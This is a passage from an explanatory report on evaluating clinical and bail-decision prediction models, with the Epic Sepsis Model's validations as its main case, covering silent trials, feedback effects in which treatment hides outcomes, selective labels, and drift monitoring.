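| 10 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.60 to 0.80 |

Testing a model at more sites gives a more precise estimate of its average performance but does not reduce the differences between sites. A health ministry choosing one model for a whole country might reasonably care about the average, but a hospital needs the prediction interval because it will use the model only on its own patients.

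The value of 0.05 is realistic. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 469 models that had at least one external validation and found that the c-statistic typically varied between settings by about 0.05. A model with an average c-statistic of 0.70 could therefore be poor in one hospital and good in another. Most models have only one or two external validations, too few to measure this variation, so the paper proposes using an estimate from the other models.

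A prediction interval assumes that the next site resembles a random draw from sites like those already tested. A rural clinic may differ from the 24 groups of hospital patients, so its result could fall outside the interval. The COVID-19 interval is probably also wide partly because the data come from an unusual period, when treatment and admission policies differed sharply between countries.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

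Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn hospitals about sepsis. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the c-statistic in Epic's documentation as 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

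Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The c-statistic was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%. By the reasoning about net benefit above, the model was worth using at this threshold only if staff would accept more than seven needless alerts for each useful one.

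Even that overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the patients it flagged. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If only those alerts were useful, the hospital had to look at about 38 flagged patients to find one such case.

The disagreement with Epic was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care for sepsis. A hospital would have had difficulty interpreting either definition without knowing how it differed from the one its own doctors used.

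The timing of the predictions also mattered. The first version of the model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, cite a study in which the model's c-statistic was 0.62 using all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than chance, when the researchers included only predictions made before the first sign that staff were planning treatment, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

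Results varied across later evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the published range as 0.47 to 0.83. The highest figure comes from a study that identified sepsis from billing codes, which supports the view that the definition of sepsis explains part of the gap.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients before using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had adjusted it. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

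| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, even when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. Epic had reported c-statistics of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own three test sites, and this time outside researchers found similar values. But Epic's figures would still have been a poor guide to setting up the model. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's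 threshold of 14.

The last row of the table concerns Epic's stated limitation that scores are unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. A hospital can easily turn this into a condition of use by having the software show no score until the hour has passed or a blood count is available. The researchers applied the same rule, so they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or only about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases. The condition is sensible, but nobody could know how many patients it left without a warning until someone counted them locally.

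These results also present the alerts favourably, because they count a patient as correctly flagged if any score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins. A nurse responding to an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become ill. For each patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the alerts more accurate.

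The second version was already in use when the researchers tested it, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which is some reassurance that the alerts did not inflate the number of cases. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

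### Silent trials

A hospital can avoid that problem by running a silent trial, in which the software calculates predictions for patients in real time but hides them from the staff treating those patients. Researchers later compare the predictions with the outcomes. For most models, this is the last chance to find a fault before the model affects anyone.

Testing a model on live data can reveal faults that a test on old records misses. A laboratory may take a blood sample at nine and report the result at noon, but the database often files the result under nine. A test on old records could therefore let the model use that result for a prediction at ten, before anyone had it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends running a model silently on the hospital's real data feed to check for delays, missing values and patients the model cannot score. *Artificial Intelligence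 for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds checks of calibration, subgroup results and the share of patients unlike those the model was built for, which is the share a domain check would refuse.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its c-statistic was 0.90 in earlier testing but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages had shifted, that the obstructions were distributed differently between left and right kidneys, and that the images came in a new format. After they corrected for these changes, the c-statistic was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. No child's treatment had depended on the failed version. A hospital could also make the image format a condition of use, which would have been hard to think of beforehand.

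A much larger silent trial tested the second version of the Epic model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, first trained it on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. It then ran silently for five and a half months in 2024, covering 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals. They judged the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis:

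| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

The choice of definition changed the c-statistic by 0.09 for the same model and patients. A condition such as "c-statistic of at least 0.88" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the definition.

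At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity against false alarms for Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases and gave a median of 3.4 hours' warning. It flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those patients had sepsis. Net benefit was positive only at low thresholds, where staff are most willing to accept false alarms.

The trial produced mixed evidence on whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. Removing predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the c-statistic for Sepsis-3, but removing those made after the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75. Some of that drop may be due to changes in which patients and predictions remained in the comparison.

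### How long a silent trial has to run

The length of a silent trial depends on how many people have the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, usually those with the outcome. Dutta and colleagues used a more exact method that calculates the sample size from the model's expected performance and the precision required.

Take the general practice again, with about 20 emergency admissions a year among its 1,000 patients. If *O* is the number of admissions it observes and *p* the share of patients admitted, the 95% confidence interval for observed over expected is roughly

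(observed/expected) × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − p)/O))

| Admissions observed | Time needed at the practice | Interval if observed equals expected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 year | 0.65 to 1.54 |
| 100 | 5 years | 0.82 to 1.21 |
| 200 | 10 years | 0.87 to 1.15 |

A ten-year trial would be impractical, because the patients and treatments would change before it finished. To shorten the wait, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one of interest. The practice could count admissions within a month, for example, though there would be even fewer of them at any one time.

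### What silent trials miss

Nobody acts on the predictions in a silent trial, so it cannot show whether nurses will trust the alerts, ignore them or neglect other patients while responding. Dutta and colleagues point out that good statistical performance in a silent trial is not the same as clinical benefit. They found only one study suggesting that an alert based on Epic's sepsis model had improved outcomes. That study compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert and relied on billing codes, so the death rate may have fallen simply because staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases.

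The recorded outcome can be incomplete too. The usual way of computing Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed counts as not having it. A correct flag for that patient would then count as a false alarm. The season also matters. The Mass General Brigham trial ran from mid-March to the end of August, so it missed most of the winter, when hospitals see more respiratory infections.

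Some hospitals cannot run a silent trial. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues already relied on the first version for patient care, and the researchers judged that silencing both versions was not feasible. They switched to the new version and ran the old one silently beside it. This allowed a fair comparison of the two but provided no period without alerts.

There is also no agreed standard for what a silent trial must include. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting and no formal guidance. A vendor's statement that a model "passed a silent trial" could refer to a trial that covered 200,000 encounters or one that ran for two weeks on one ward. A deployer should ask how many outcomes occurred, how the researchers defined them and what result would have counted as a failure.

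### Wide validation or local validation

Researchers broadly agree that a model needs testing outside the place where its developers built it. They differ on how much weight to give large studies across many sites and how much to give a new test at each site that adopts the model.

A study of many sites can show why a model's performance varies between them, which no single hospital can do. Wong and colleagues compared four health systems and found that the Epic model did worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients, and better where more of the sepsis began before patients reached a ward. A hospital can use such findings to predict which group it belongs to. Large studies also have enough outcomes to measure errors in small groups of patients, and one skilled team can apply the same definitions at every site.

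The argument for local testing follows from the prediction intervals. Van Leeuwen and colleagues stress that further external validations will not reduce the uncertainty about a new setting, and that the model should be tested where it will be used. The argument is stronger when each hospital retrains the model on its own records, because no two hospitals then have quite the same model. A study at four hospitals tests Epic's procedure for training the model rather than the version a fifth hospital will use.

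Testing a model locally is hardest for small organisations. At Mass General Brigham, researchers had to match the model's inputs to the hospital's records, write database queries for three definitions of sepsis and check a sample of patients by hand. A rural hospital may employ nobody who can do this, but its larger problem is a lack of cases. The group's two critical access hospitals, a category of small and mostly rural American hospitals, together had 102 cases of sepsis during the trial by the Sepsis-3 definition and 31 by the Adult Sepsis Event definition. At the latter rate, one such hospital would need about three years to collect 100 cases. A small benefit office or county court would have the same shortage of cases.

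Relying on evidence from elsewhere also has a drawback for these hospitals. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices to a registered trial. Most of those trials took place at single academic centres or in well-funded health systems, so performance in community and rural hospitals is largely unknown. The hospitals least able to run their own test are therefore the least represented in published ones. The Mass General Brigham trial is a partial exception. The model ranked patients as well at the two small hospitals as in the group overall, but those hospitals belonged to a large system that ran the test for them.

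The value of a small local test depends on what it measures. For a typical model with a c-statistic near 0.7, a site needs about 35 people with the outcome to bring the standard error of its own estimate down to 0.05, the usual variation between sites. With fewer, the average from other sites is a better guide to how well the model ranks local patients. The general practice would need nearly two years to reach 35.

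Calibration is different because it can vary much more between sites. The prediction interval for the COVID-19 model implies a standard deviation between sites of about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. A hospital with only about five deaths could estimate its own ratio of observed to expected deaths with a standard error no larger than that, so its estimate would be crude but more informative than the international average.

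Combining results from other sites with a local test is better than relying on either alone. Suppose a model averages 0.70 at other sites, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and scores 0.62 in a small local test, with a standard error of 0.05. The two results should get equal weight, so the best estimate for the site is 0.66, with a standard error of about 0.035. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend both kinds of study, with a local one before a hospital starts using the model. Requiring 100 local outcomes would probably lead staff at small sites to abandon useful models or approve tests too small to detect anything.

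PPV is easier to check than sensitivity because staff need to follow only the flagged patients. With 200 flagged patients, a true PPV of 13% would usually produce a measured PPV between about 8% and 18%, and a true PPV of 26% would usually produce one between about 20% and 32%. A small hospital could collect that many in weeks or months and tell whether its PPV was closer to Michigan's or Oregon's. It would not learn how many cases the model missed, so it would have to rely on larger studies for that.

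A hospital whose staff would accept four needless alerts for each useful one could therefore adopt the sepsis model on these terms: "In the first hour, the software shows no score without a blood count. Alerts stay hidden until 200 patients have crossed the threshold. If fewer than 20% of them had sepsis, the head of nursing keeps the alerts off." Michigan would have failed this test at a threshold of 14. Its staff could then have raised the threshold, which would have missed more than the 40% of cases the model already missed, or accepted more false alarms than they had first said they would.

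## When acting on a prediction changes or hides the outcome

Developers fit and validate a model on outcomes recorded under the old practice. In a silent trial, nobody acts on the predictions, so they cannot affect the outcomes. Once a prediction leads a nurse or a judge to act differently, the recorded outcome may not be the one that would have occurred without the model.

### When treatment works

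Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would deteriorate without extra care. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 40%. Staff treat all 1,000 and prevent half of the deteriorations, so the hospital records only 200 among the flagged patients, a PPV of 20%. Recorded sensitivity falls too. If another 100 patients deteriorate without being flagged, the model identified 400 of 500 cases (80%), but the hospital records 200 of 300 (67%). More effective treatment makes the model look even worse. If staff prevented three-quarters of the deteriorations, the recorded PPV would be 10%.

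Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. In their example, a model warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure does not fall, and the correct warning is recorded as a false alarm.

This can turn a sensible condition of use into a harmful one. The sepsis rule at the end of the previous section required a PPV of at least 20% before staff saw any alerts. A model with Oregon's PPV of 26% would pass, but it would fail a repeat check a year after the hospital switched the alerts on if early treatment had prevented a third of the cases. A control chart that tracked PPV would raise the same false alarm.

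Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how large the distortion can get in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They kept a published model based on hospital records unchanged, but altered some of the recorded treatments and outcomes as if staff had acted on its alerts. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.24. Successful treatment removed bad outcomes among high-scoring patients, so most of those that remained were among low-scoring patients. The resulting c-statistic, far below 0.5, makes the model look as if it ranks patients backwards.

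Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, warn that a sepsis model retrained on such records could come to treat dangerous symptoms as a sign of low risk, because the patients who had them received early treatment and survived.

A low PPV can also mean that the model is bad. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the poor results for Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan might partly reflect successful treatment. That explanation requires staff to have seen the scores and acted on them effectively, and a low PPV is not evidence that they did.

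### When staff withhold treatment

A harmful model can look better after deployment. Suppose a hospital treats two groups of 100 patients, and 80 of the first group and 60 of the second survive. A new model correctly predicts that the second group has worse prospects. The hospital decides that these patients are not worth treating, and only 30 of them survive.

| | First group survives | Second group survives | Deaths | c-statistic |
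|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: both groups treated | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 | 0.62 |
| After: only the first group treated | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 90 | 0.75 |

The model now separates the groups better, but 30 more people have died. Its prediction was accurate, but the hospital needed to know how much treatment helped each group. Treatment doubled survival in the second group.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten life but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre ends up treating the patients who benefit least.

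They prove when this happens in a deliberately simple setting. Patients belong to one of two groups, and the treatment and the outcome are each yes or no. Before deployment, staff treat everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and both outcomes remain possible in each group. A model is "self-fulfilling" if its c-statistic stays the same or rises after deployment, and "harmful" if outcomes get worse for one of the groups. The result has two parts:

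- If the model predicts something desirable, such as survival, and treatment does not reduce the chance of it in either group, the model is self-fulfilling.
- The model is harmful exactly when the new policy takes treatment away from a group it helps, or gives treatment to a group it hurts.

Both hold in the example above. Only one group's treatment changes, so if that group had the worse prospects and loses a treatment that helps, the gap between the groups widens and the c-statistic rises. If the hospital had previously treated no one, the same policy would have given a useful treatment to the group with better prospects. The gap would widen again, but this time because people were better off. The meaning of a change in the c-statistic therefore depends on past practice and on whom the hospital now treats:

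| New policy | Staff used to treat everyone | Staff used to treat no one |
|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with good prospects | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

Neither part of the result depends on how accurate the model was beforehand, so a policy built on the model may not help anyone even if the model did extremely well in external validation.

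Few real hospitals treat everyone or no one, and the proof does not cover hospitals that treated only some patients, or predictors with many values. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation, and they advise against relying on it for new models. They also ran simulations, again with two groups, in which treatment helped on average but could hurt one group. These simulations also produced harmful self-fulfilling models, even without extreme treatment effects, and the c-statistic could rise by more than 0.1.

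Checking calibration would expose the harm in the two-group example, because the model predicted 60% survival for the second group and 30% survived. But if a hospital required calibration to stay good, it would reject every model that improved outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is well calibrated both before and after deployment, either no group's treatment has changed or the change made no difference to the outcome. Such a model is useless for choosing treatments, though it could still help a hospital plan its beds.

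Refitting the model to the new records removes even this warning, since the updated version would correctly predict 30% survival for the second group. Balcarcel and colleagues describe how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. In their example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient goes without ECMO and dies. After retraining on such deaths, the model predicts 0% for similar patients. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

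In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss the most extreme case, a prediction that a patient in a coma will do badly. If doctors withdraw life support from 100 patients because of this prediction, all 100 die and the recorded PPV is 100%, whether two or forty of them would otherwise have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the point to predictions that were right. Even if a patient would have died anyway, the patient still dies because staff withdrew treatment, so the death is not evidence that the prediction was correct.

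*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves less data to learn from. It also suggests looking at patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. These patients are informative but probably unusual, because doctors and families are more likely to persist when they see some reason for hope.

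### Outcomes nobody observes

A court that releases a defendant before trial can later check whether they came to their hearing or committed another crime. If the court detains the defendant, nobody learns what they would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes how past decisions like these determine whose outcomes ("labels") anyone observes.

A model fitted to the released defendants estimates how often defendants reoffend when a judge has considered them safe to release, though its users may think it applies more broadly. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates what happens to people for whom a human has already made a particular prediction.

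*Man and machine* (2026) explains that if judges also act on things the record omits, released defendants are not a reliable guide to how detained defendants with the same record would have behaved. Suppose two men have identical records, but one man's employer comes to court and promises to keep his job open. The judge releases him and detains the other. A model that uses only the records would assign the second man the first man's risk.

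*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the problem pervasive wherever decisions screen people in or out. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. When the model would have refused someone the loan officers had approved, he could check its prediction against the repayment record. But applicants the officers had refused had no repayment record, so he couldn't check the model when it would have approved them.

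If loan officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants and the model would have approved 100 of those 300, the records don't show how many of those 100 would have defaulted. The number could be anything from 0 to 100, and more records from the same officers would not narrow that range without further assumptions.

Differences between decision-makers can help. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which works like this for two judges who each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases:

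1. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict judge releases 800.
2. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 900 and uses the model to remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk.
3. The evaluator counts how many of the remaining 800 failed to appear, and compares this with the strict judge's 800.

Everyone in the comparison was released, so every outcome is known. If fewer of the model's 800 failed to appear than of the strict judge's 800, the model chose better at the same release rate. The method works only if cases reach judges more or less at random, and it provides no outcomes for the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained.

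### Designs that recover the comparison

Each treated patient or detained defendant receives only one decision, but the evaluator needs to know what would have happened under another. The designs below estimate this using data on other people.

| Design | Who is compared | Main assumption | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding scores at random | People whose scores staff can and can't see | The score affects people only through the decision | People whom a visible score would have helped |
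| Staggered rollout | Sites with the model and sites still waiting | Both would otherwise have followed the same trend | People at sites that wait for a useful model |
| Randomized trial of the policy | Teams with and without the model | One team's access does not affect the others | People in whichever arm does worse |
| Causal adjustment | Treated and untreated people with similar records | The records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome | People affected by a wrong conclusion |

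The hospital with 1,000 flagged patients could hide the flag for 100 of them, chosen at random. Doctors would still treat these patients as they saw fit. If none of the 100 got the extra treatment, about 40 would deteriorate, and the hospital could estimate the PPV at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. The treatment could have prevented about 20 of those deteriorations. An interval of 35% to 45% would require hiding about 370 flags, which would lead to about 74 preventable deteriorations.

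Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once clinicians rely on a model and its use has become standard care. The objection is weaker when a model is first introduced and nobody knows whether it helps. In the two-group example above, hiding the prediction from doctors would have saved lives. The objection is also weaker if staff can treat only some of the flagged patients, because a lottery then changes who gets treatment without reducing how many do.

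The same design solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose a court randomly shows its judges a risk score in half of its cases, with these results per 1,000 cases:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 300 | 280 |
| Released and failed to appear | 100 | 90 |
| Would fail to appear if released (unknown) | *N* | *N* |
| Detained needlessly | 400 − *N* | 370 − *N* |

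Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both columns, apart from chance. Of the 300 defendants detained without the score, *N* − 100 would have failed to appear, so the judges detained the other 400 − *N* needlessly. *N* cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one column from the other. Showing the score led to 30 fewer needless detentions and 10 fewer missed hearings, though the total number of needless detentions is still unknown.

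Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this reasoning in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to require cash bail saw a score and a recommendation in 948 cases and neither in 943. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 76% of cases when it was shown and 70% when it was hidden. Seeing the score and recommendation did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), describes it as the first field experiment of its kind. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses a later trial in Utah.

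The calculation requires that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, since knowing might change how they behave. It also requires that one case does not affect another. A judge who sees scores in half the cases may start guessing them in the rest, which would make the score seem less influential than it is.

A trial like this also detects effects that a study of the score alone cannot. Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. She argues that a recommendation reduces the blame judges face if a released defendant commits a violent crime. If so, two courts with equally accurate scores could get different results because one shows judges a recommendation and the other shows them only a number.

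A hospital group can stagger the rollout of a model by introducing it ward by ward, ideally in random order. Suppose deaths fall from 10% to 8% on the first ward, and from 10% to 9% over the same months on a ward still waiting for the model. A before-and-after comparison on the first ward would attribute the whole fall of 2 percentage points to the model, even though deaths fell half as much on the ward without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that before-and-after comparisons suffer from such background trends and from other policies that change at the same time.

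Every ward eventually gets the model, which makes the design easier to defend to staff than a permanent control group. But the comparison ends when the last ward joins, so the hospital can't use it to check the model a year later. The design also commits the hospital to a full rollout before it has the results, unless someone has the authority to stop halfway.

**Randomized trials of the policy.** Van Amsterdam and colleagues regard a cluster-randomized trial as the best test of whether deploying a model is safe. Researchers randomly assign doctors or hospitals to work with or without the model, then compare average outcomes across all patients in each arm. In the two-group example, survival would be 55% with the model and 70% without it, so the trial would reveal the harm even if nobody had asked who benefits from treatment.

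A trial that randomized patients individually would need only about 160 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. For a difference of 2 percentage points, from 70% to 68%, it would need about 8,400 in each arm. Randomizing doctors instead increases these numbers, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

Balcarcel and colleagues object that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Fosset and colleagues add that medical definitions can change during a trial, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016. They favour adaptive trials, which allow planned changes while the trial is running. A trial can also test a policy that includes updates, such as showing doctors the score from a model that the hospital refits every January, so an update need not make the results obsolete. But if a trial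 finds no benefit, the average outcomes do not show whether the predictions were wrong, the staff ignored them or the treatment did not work.

**Causal adjustment.** Where nobody can randomize, analysts can try to reconstruct the comparison from records. Suppose staff treat only some of the 1,000 flagged patients, and treat the severe cases more often:

| | Flagged | Untreated | Untreated and deteriorated |
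|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 100 | 60 |
| Mild | 500 | 250 | 50 |

Of the 350 untreated patients, 110 (31%) deteriorated. That rate underestimates the PPV because most of the untreated patients were mild cases. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each untreated severe patient as five flagged patients and each untreated mild patient as two. The estimate becomes (60 × 5 + 50 × 2)/1,000, or 40%.

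This works only if the untreated severe patients resemble the treated ones in everything else that affects their outcomes. If doctors left some severe patients untreated because they looked better than their records suggested, 40% is too low as well. No patient has to go without a score, but nobody can confirm the assumption from the records alone.

Developers can use similar methods when they build a model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend "prediction under intervention", in which the model estimates a patient's risk under a specified treatment, such as survival with and without ECMO. The hospital in the two-group example failed to ask how risk would differ with treatment. Ideally, the developer would have data from a randomized trial of the treatment. According to Ansari and colleagues, simply adding treatment as a predictor to an ordinary model can make matters worse. Sicker patients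 get more treatment, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

### Correcting the PPV of a model in use

Ansari and colleagues use causal adjustment to estimate how well a deployed model would perform if nobody had acted on its alerts. Their formula for PPV is

true PPV = recorded PPV − *C*/*A*

*A* is the share of all patients whom the model flags. *C* is the change the model has caused in the share of all patients who deteriorate, and is negative if the model helps. To estimate *C*, the analyst multiplies the share of patients who now receive the treatment by its average effect on them, then subtracts the same product for the period before deployment.

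Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients come from 5,000 in the hospital, so *A* is 0.2. Nobody received the treatment before, and now a fifth of patients do. The treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points, so *C* is 0.2 × (−0.2), or −0.04. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.40, which is the flagged patients' risk without treatment. The formulas for sensitivity and specificity also depend on *C*. The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, because the method assumes that the model affects treatment only through its alerts.

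To test the method, Ansari and colleagues simulated a million patients and 100 clinicians, and repeated the simulation 100 times with alerts that had increasing influence on treatment. In the simplest of four scenarios, a new treatment was introduced with the model. In the most complicated, something else, such as a new blood test, also led clinicians to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, the recorded sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the recorded PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios.

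These results show that the algebra works when its assumptions hold, but the method has not yet been tested in a live deployment. Real doctors decide whom to treat partly on facts about the patient that the model lacks, and the simulation left out this problem, the most likely one. Its simulated clinicians could see such facts but ignored them when choosing whom to treat in every scenario. When doctors do use them, the estimated effect of treatment is biased unless the analyst has recorded the same facts.

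The error in the corrected PPV depends on how many extra treatments the alerts cause. If every alert leads to one additional treatment, and the estimated effect of treatment is wrong by 5 percentage points both before and after deployment, the corrected PPV is also wrong by 5 points. With one additional treatment for every five alerts, it is wrong by 1 point. If an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do, so the error is close to zero.

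The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient, so it would not yet suit Epic's sepsis model, which scores patients repeatedly. A hospital with a suitable model could use the method while also hiding a small, random share of flags. If the corrected PPV matched the PPV among patients whose flags were hidden, the hospital would have some evidence for an assumption it could not otherwise check, and could reasonably hide fewer flags afterward.

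## Monitoring performance after deployment

Even after correcting for the effects of treatment, a hospital knows only how well a model predicted in the past. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change, so the hospital needs to keep checking the model for as long as it is in use. The most informative checks require patient outcomes, which can take months to arrive and years to accumulate, so hospitals also watch for earlier signs of trouble.

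### Kinds of drift

Some drift changes which people a model scores, and some changes what happens to people whose records look the same. The probability of meeting a person with record *x* and outcome *y* is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how common the record is and P(y | x) is how likely the outcome is among people who have it.

Input drift is a change in P(x). Suppose the invented clinic takes on the residents of a nursing home. Its patients are now older, but if an 80-year-old with a given history is as likely to be admitted as before, a model that estimated such patients' risk correctly still does. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). If a new vaccine halves emergency admissions among the over-70s, the model now overstates their risk because their records stay the same.

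A change in recording can affect both the size of a patient group and its risk. If a neighbouring hospital stops sending its discharge records, more of the clinic's patients will appear to have had no hospital stay last year. The group without a recorded stay will grow, and its risk will rise because it now includes people who were in hospital.

Models can also cause drift. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation using data from 130,000 critical care admissions. The simulation showed that models based on patient records may impair their own later performance and that of other models in the same unit.

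### Signals that need no outcomes

The table lists seven signals, roughly in the order in which a deployer can use them.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or altered inputs | At the time of prediction | Broken data feeds, changed units or forms | How much the predictions suffer |
| Input drift | Within weeks | A new mix of people, or new recording habits | A change in risk among people with the same record |
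| Score drift | Within weeks | A change in workload | Whether the new scores are right |
| User overrides | Once staff have responded to enough flags | Distrust or overload | Whether the staff or the model was right |
| Calibration | After outcomes arrive | Risks that are too high or too low | Whether treatment caused the gap |
| Error rates | After outcomes arrive, usually with more cases | Needless flags and missed cases | Why the rates changed |
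| Outcomes for everyone | After months or years | Whether people are doing better or worse | How much of the change is due to the model |

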